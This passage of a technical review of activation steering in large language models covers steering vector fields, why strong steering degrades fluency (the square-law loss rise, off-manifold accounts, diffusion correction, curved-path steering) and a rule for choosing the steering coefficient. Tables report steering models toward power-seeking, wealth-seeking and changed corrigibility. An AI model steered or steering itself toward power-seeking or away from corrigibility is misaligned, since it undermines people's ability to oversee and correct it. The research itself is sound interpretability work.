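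Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, tested whether effective directions vary between activations. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 15 with two methods that moved activations by equal distances. One used a fixed difference-of-means vector. The other steered towards the average of the 64 stored activations from target answers that were closest to the current activation. The second method raised accuracy more on corrigibility and coordination with other AI systems, two behaviours that respond well to steering. Neither method worked on narcissism.

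Their full method trains a small network to score activations for the concept and steers along the gradient of that score at several layers at once. On multiple-choice tests of seven behaviours, it reached an average accuracy of 87.2%, compared with 64.3% for fixed vectors at several layers. It also raised narcissism to 90.2%, while fixed vectors left it near 50%. The nearest-neighbour test better isolates the effect of letting the direction depend on position, because the full method also replaces the difference of averages with a trained classifier.

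Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but performed about equally well. He similarly concludes that steering is unreliable where a single linear direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

These results are good evidence that the best direction differs between prompts, but weaker evidence that it changes as α varies on a single prompt, which this kind of reversal requires. An experimenter could test this by computing the gradient at several values of α on one prompt and checking whether its cosine with v falls to zero where the measured effect peaks.

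## Why strong steering destroys fluency

Steering makes a model's predictions worse even at the smallest strengths, where a reader would notice nothing wrong with the text. The damage is tiny at first because it grows with the square of the coefficient. At high strength, the model repeats itself and produces stray symbols and unreadable text, and researchers disagree about why.

### The cost of a small push

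Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, so a higher value means worse predictions. Theorem 3.8 of Taimeskhanov and colleagues gives its rise for small α, in the simplified model where every logit is a straight line in α:

increase in cross-entropy ≈ ½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over contexts)

M is the slope of a token's logit, and the variance uses the unsteered probabilities. The formula has no term in α itself.

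Under the softmax formula, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM), where M is the token's slope, and then rescales. Let K(α) be the logarithm of the average of exp(αM) under the unsteered probabilities. A token's log-probability then changes by αM − K(α). If the model has learned the true probabilities, as the theory assumes, the tokens that come next have an average slope of M̄₀, the mean of M at α = 0. The loss therefore rises by K(α) − αM̄₀. For small α, K(α) is about αM̄₀ + ½α² × the variance of M at α = 0, so the loss rises by about ½α² × that variance.

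A perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, so steering it in either direction makes its predictions worse, but only slightly if the push is small.

In the three-word example from the section on softmax ("okay", "happy" and "ecstatic", with slopes 0, 1 and 2), the variance of the slopes is 0.125.

| α | Change in log-odds of "happy" against "okay" | Actual rise in cross-entropy | Rise predicted by the square law |
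|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.469 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.35 | 1.56 |

Going from α = 0.5 to α = 1 doubles the change in log-odds but multiplies the increase in loss by almost five, so weaker steering changes the log-odds more per unit of added loss. At large α, the simplified model's loss rises linearly, here by 1.87 per unit of α. In a real transformer, the loss has to level off because normalization keeps the logits finite.

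In the million-token test that showed this plateau, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found a U-shaped curve around α = 0 in every model. They point out that the square law holds only near zero, which an earlier report of an α² trend had left unclear. The U shape is fairly weak evidence for the formula, because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close to its minimum. Comparing the measured curvature with the variance in the formula would be a stricter test.

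Their conclusion that steering "necessarily degrades global performance" needs some qualification, because cross-entropy on web text rises with the intended change of behaviour as well as with any real damage. Most web text isn't joyful, so a model steered towards joy will predict it badly even if it writes flawless cheerful prose. The simplified theory includes only the intended change, since it has no layers that could malfunction. Researchers mostly explain why the text turns into nonsense by saying that strong steering pushes activations off-manifold.

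### Which region an activation leaves

A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved shape inside a larger space, such as a circle drawn on a sheet of paper. An activation has thousands of entries, but activations from ordinary text fill only a small part of the space those entries span. Xu and colleagues assume that, for inputs the model handles stably, the activation at a given layer lies within a small distance of some low-dimensional set with high probability. Training fits the later layers to activations near that set but doesn't directly shape how they process activations far from it.

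A straight push can leave such a region in two ways. One is by cutting across a curve. Suppose a model places the seven days of the week evenly around a circle of radius 1. A straight line from one day to the next stays within 0.10 of the circle, but a line to the day three places further on gets as far as 0.78 from it, close to the centre, where no day lies.

The other way is to overshoot. An activation that starts on the circle and moves a distance t along the tangent ends up √(1 + t²) − 1 from the circle, which is 0.005 at t = 0.1, 0.12 at t = 0.5 and 1.24 at t = 2. This distance grows roughly with the square of t when t is small and roughly in proportion to t when t is large. Steering can also overshoot a flat region, because flat regions have edges too. At α = 3, a difference-of-means vector moves the average activation without the trait past the average with it, by twice the distance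 between the two averages, to a point where there may be no real activations.

The distinction matters for the remedy. A curved path fixes the first problem and may do nothing for the second.

It is hard to measure how far a steered activation is from the region of real ones. One option is the average distance from the steered activation to its nearest neighbours in a large store of real activations. Another is the Fréchet distance, which compares the mean and covariance of two sets of activations. Luo and colleagues report a Fréchet distance of 2.60 between two sets of real activations from Llama 8B, which is the sampling error, and 6.91 between real activations and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them. Because the Fréchet distance compares whole sets, it cannot be used to tell whether a single token's activation is outside the region.

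To measure curvature, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, trained autoencoders on activations for four concepts and divided the distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance. They found ratios well above 1 and concluded that activation space is not flat. The ratios don't establish this because, as they define the ratio, the straight line runs through the autoencoder's compressed space while the surface distance is measured in activation space. A perfectly flat surface that the decoder stretches by a factor of two would also score 2.

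Most of these measures use raw activations, although the next layer receives a normalized copy. An activation twice as long as any real one is far from real activations in raw distance, but after normalization it may be an ordinary input to the next layer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that extra length lowered perplexity under strong steering, which is a reason not to count length as distance.

### Preference, utility and a decay curve

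Xu and colleagues express the off-manifold idea in equations, with m as the steering coefficient. They separate strong steering's effect on preference (whether the model leans toward or away from the concept) from its effect on utility (whether the model can still do the task).

They start from a question with two matched answers, A⁺ showing the concept and A⁻ showing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. They assume that the probability of each answer is a product of the two things, with utility shared by both answers. It follows that

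preference log-odds = log P(A⁺) − log P(A⁻)

utility log-odds = log [ (P(A⁺) + P(A⁻)) / (1 − P(A⁺) − P(A⁻)) ]

If A⁺ has a probability of 3% and A⁻ of 1%, the preference log-odds are 1.1. The utility is 4%, or −3.2 in log-odds.

As the strength moved away from zero, preference changed linearly at first, then curved and levelled off, as described earlier. Utility peaked near m = 0, declined on both sides and then levelled off.

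Utility here is the combined probability of two particular texts, so a steered model that would write a different but equally good review scores lower. It also depends on preference. If steering tripled the 3% and cut the 1% to a third, utility would rise from 4% to 9.3%. Xu and colleagues saw utility rise slightly at small non-zero strengths in some cases. They take this to mean that the unsteered activation is not always exactly on the region, but the definition of utility alone could produce the same rise.

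They then introduce a validity function D(m), a number between 0 and 1 for how well the remaining layers can process the steered activation:

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₀ is the strength at which the line of steered activations meets the region, L sets how far the activation can go before validity drops, and p sets how fast it drops. Positive and negative strengths get separate values of all three. This is a convenient smooth curve with a slow tail, which they borrowed from statistics. They did not derive it from the transformer. The fitted equations are

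preference log-odds = (k m + β) D(m) + δ

utility log-odds = β′ D′(m) + δ′

The term k m is the push along the concept, β is where the prompt starts, and δ is an offset. Utility has no k m term because the steering direction is assumed to be nearly perpendicular to whatever direction carries utility. Under this assumption, steering lowers utility only through its effect on validity.

The shape of the preference curve can vary considerably with p. The table uses k = 1, L = 4 and zero for the other constants.

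| m | Preference with p = ½ | Preference with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| very large | 2.00 | 0 |

One setting gives a plateau and the other a rise and fall. The theory doesn't say which to expect.

For difference-of-means vectors, the utility equation had an R² (the share of variation a curve explains) of 0.97 to 0.99, similar to that of the preference fit reported earlier.

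### How little the close fit proves

The two-sided preference curve has nine free parameters: three for D on each side, plus k, β and δ. A high R² from a curve this flexible is hardly evidence that a manifold exists.

The formula can also arise without a manifold. When steering acts after the last block, the log-odds between two tokens are (a + ρb)/√(1 + 2cρ + ρ²), as derived in the section on normalization. The expression under the root equals (ρ + c)² + (1 − c²), so apart from a constant factor, which k and β absorb, this is the equation above with m₀ = −c, L = 1 − c², p = ½ and δ = 0. Rotation towards the steering vector would therefore be enough to fit the formula perfectly. The match isn't exact in the experiments, which steered middle layers and scored whole answers. But we can't tell from the fit whether the later layers fail on unfamiliar activations or normalization turns a push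 into a rotation. The fitted values of p would help, since rotation alone predicts ½.

As a stricter test, Xu and colleagues fitted the curves on training questions and applied them unchanged to test questions. For difference-of-means vectors, the preference curve kept an R² between 0.75 and 0.99 in five of six cases. In the sixth, Gemma 2 9B on questions about psychopathy, R² fell to −0.14, worse than always guessing the average. Refitting on the test questions raised it to 0.89, so the curve's shape was adequate but its fitted parameters did not transfer. This may be because β depends on where each prompt starts. Curves for changes to the model's weights transferred much worse, with one R² of −12. Utility curves for difference-of-means vectors transferred better than the preference curves, with an R² of at least 0.97 in five of six cases.

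According to this account, D falls because activations move away from the region, but Xu and colleagues fit D to the outputs and never measured how far the activations moved. Someone could compute the distance from each steered activation to real ones and check whether it predicts the loss of utility across different vectors. If the account is right, steering along a direction that stays near the region should reduce utility less than steering at the same relative strength along one that leaves it.

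The same paper proposes SPLIT, a way to train steering vectors that keeps both answers probable while widening the gap between them. On the AxBench concepts with Gemma 2 9B, an AI judge gave its vectors 1.85 out of 2 for expressing the concept, against 1.16 for the difference of means. The combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency was 1.65 against 1.06. These gains aren't evidence for or against the manifold explanation, because the training objective doesn't involve a manifold. It rewards keeping good answers likely, which should help whatever the cause of the damage.

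### Pulling activations back or steering along curves

Interventions are better evidence than curve fits. If steering reduces fluency by pushing activations out of the region they normally occupy, moving them back towards it or keeping them inside it should improve fluency at the same concept strength.

Luo and colleagues tested the first option with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic samples. They trained it on a billion activations from ordinary web text. To correct a steered activation, they blended it half and half with random noise and had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should resemble a real activation but keep most of what the steering added.

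They compared this with plain addition on three tasks and plotted concept strength against fluency as the coefficient varied. The corrected curve was better on all three:

- **Sparse-autoencoder features.** On 500 random features in Llama 8B, an AI judge gave higher concept scores at the same fluency.
- **Personas.** For three behavioural traits in the instruction-tuned version, the corrected activations again scored higher on the trait at equal fluency. For the evil persona, plain addition at a coefficient of 2 and corrected addition at 3 both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency.
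- **Sentiment.** With the added vector 1.2 times as long as an average activation, plain addition gave the same average loss per token (2.6) as corrected addition at 1.6 times.

The correction therefore allowed between a third and a half more push at the same fluency in the last two examples. Strong steering still damaged fluency, however. A score of 34 out of 100 is poor, and the answers steered toward evil are full of broken grammar even with the correction.

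Denoising does more than undo part of the steering. Weaker steering without denoising would only move results along the curve for plain steering, and the corrected results lie beyond that curve. Diffusion models with more training also gave better steering on Llama 1B, as expected if the correction depends on how well the diffusion model has learned the region where real activations lie. That comparison averages over steering vectors at least as long as the activation itself, where the correction helps most. The correction also does slight damage, since noising and denoising real, unsteered activations raised Llama 8B's loss by 0.05.

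*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compares steering along a curve with steering in a straight line. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each correct answer. A smooth curve through these averages is a loop for weekdays and months and an open line for letters and ages. They then replaced the model's activation with points along a path between two averages, either straight or following the curve, and recorded the next-token probabilities at 50 points.

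Steering along the curve moved probability in order from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering along the straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle of the line unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day of the week. The score for each path measures how far its output probabilities strayed from those the model produces without intervention.

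| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path stayed about 2.8 times closer on average. Both paths begin and end at the same averages, so concept strength is the same at the two ends. In a reverse test, a search for activations whose outputs would follow the natural sequence found paths that lay closer to the curve than a straight line did.

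This is the clearest evidence that a curved region exists and that leaving it has consequences, but it covers a narrow case. The straight path runs between two real averages, so the experiment tests cutting across a curve but not overshooting, which is what a large α does. It also measures only a single next token and does not score free text. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown whether refusal or sycophancy has this kind of geometry.

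Raval and colleagues tried a curved method, Curveball steering, on such behaviours. It uses polynomial kernel PCA to convert each activation into a few coordinates built from products of its entries, adds the steering direction in those coordinates, and converts the result back. A straight step in the new coordinates follows a curve in the original space. The method then adds back, unchanged, the part of the activation that the coordinates miss. The table gives the largest gains, measured in percentage points of probability of the matching answer for the first four traits and in a judge's score out of 100 for the rest.

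| Trait | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, plain | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
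| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball won ten of the sixteen comparisons, tied one and lost five, four of them on Llama, so the abstract's "consistently outperforms" is too strong. The plain method's tiny effects on Phi's multiple-choice questions also look like the result of steering too weakly. Its vector has length 1, and a step in the kernel coordinates is a different size, so the same coefficients may not change the activations by the same amount.

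The comparison scores the trait and not the quality of the text, so it doesn't measure fluency. Raval and colleagues did measure distance from the region on artificial data, using points on patches of a sphere whose curvature they varied. The two methods performed alike at low curvature, but at high curvature Curveball strayed about a third as far from the surface as the other method. A sphere suits a method built on low-degree polynomials, so this result shows that Curveball works when its assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds for language models.

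### Or does the prompt just drown?

A simpler explanation does not require a manifold. As α grows, the steering vector makes up more and more of each layer's input, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in the limit the output no longer depends on the prompt. A model in that state cannot write sensible text because its next token does not depend on what it has just written.

Both accounts predict that fluency declines little at first, then rapidly, and then levels off. They differ on the following points.

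| Question | Activations leave the region | The prompt drowns |
|---|---|---|
| Do two vectors of equal relative strength do equal damage? | No, a vector that stays near the region does less | Roughly yes |
| What does broken text look like? | Strange, but still shaped by the preceding words | The same probabilities at every position |
| What if a real activation from another prompt replaces this one? | Fluent text, possibly off topic | Damage, since the context is gone |

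The evidence suggests that a steering vector's direction, as well as its size, affects how much it damages fluency. Azizi and colleagues improved generated text in every condition they tested by removing a part of the steering vector, which shortened it by less than 3%, so size alone can't explain the improvement. The evidence doesn't clearly support the idea that damage comes from pushing activations off the manifold where they normally lie, either. Aparin and Gaintseva found that larger rotations along the directions in which activations vary most did more damage than random ones, the opposite of what we would expect if damage depended only on distance from the manifold. Movement within the manifold can also be harmful, presumably because it swaps one context for another.

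The form of the broken text is also evidence against the steering vector completely drowning out the original activation at the strengths people use. Luo and colleagues print a sentiment-steered continuation of "I'm still" that is about creating a new website and then starts to repeat itself. To repeat a phrase of several words, the model must use information about which word came last. A fully drowned model would draw every token from one fixed distribution. This is one example that the researchers selected, but a calculation also supports the conclusion. Adding a perpendicular vector 1.2 times as long as the activation leaves the original component at 64% of the normalized input's length. Reducing it to 10% takes a vector ten times as long as the activation.

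The weekday experiment comes closest to settling the third question. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the activation on both paths, so both lost the original equally, yet the outputs still differed by a factor of almost three. Where the activation ended up must therefore matter separately from how much of the prompt survived at that position. However, they changed an activation inside a short question, where the surrounding tokens could still supply context.

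None of these experiments directly compares the two accounts. Both are probably right at different strengths: moderate steering does damage because later layers handle unfamiliar inputs badly, and the prompt loses its influence only when the vector is several times as long as the activation. An experimenter could check by steering many unrelated prompts and measuring, at each α, how fluent the text is and how similar the next-token probabilities are across prompts. If fluency collapses while the prompts still give different predictions, the collapse isn't caused by the vector drowning out the prompt.

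### Choosing a coefficient in two steps

An operator doesn't need to know which account is right to choose a strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest a rule with two steps:

1. Find α*, the largest strength before the model clearly degenerates. The signs are that the next-token probability piles up on a few tokens, or that the output stops depending on the prompt. Search only between 0 and α*.
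2. Within that range, pick the strength that shows the most of the concept without exceeding a quality budget, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy.

The square law gives a starting guess for the second step. If the loss rises by 0.02 at α = 1 and the largest acceptable rise is 0.18, the guess is α = 3. The guess may be off because the law fails away from zero. In the three-word example, the loss at α = 2 rose almost twice as much as the law predicted.

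The choice of budget affects the answer a lot. Cross-entropy on web text penalizes the intended change along with the damage, so it can rule out a strength at which the model writes well. A fluency judge avoids this problem, but the minimum score it must give then limits how much of the trait is available, as in Morise's sweep. The signs in the first step can also mislead, because a fluent model can correctly put nearly all its probability on one token, so the operator should compare against the unsteered model on the same prompts. The model can also start looping whole phrases before either sign appears, in which case α* is too high and the operator has to rely on the budget to detect the loops.

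The rule replaces a blind grid search with a shorter one, which is all Taimeskhanov and colleagues claim for it. It yields one coefficient for all prompts, so a value that stays within the budget on average can still be too strong for some of them. They leave rules that adapt the strength to each prompt to future work.
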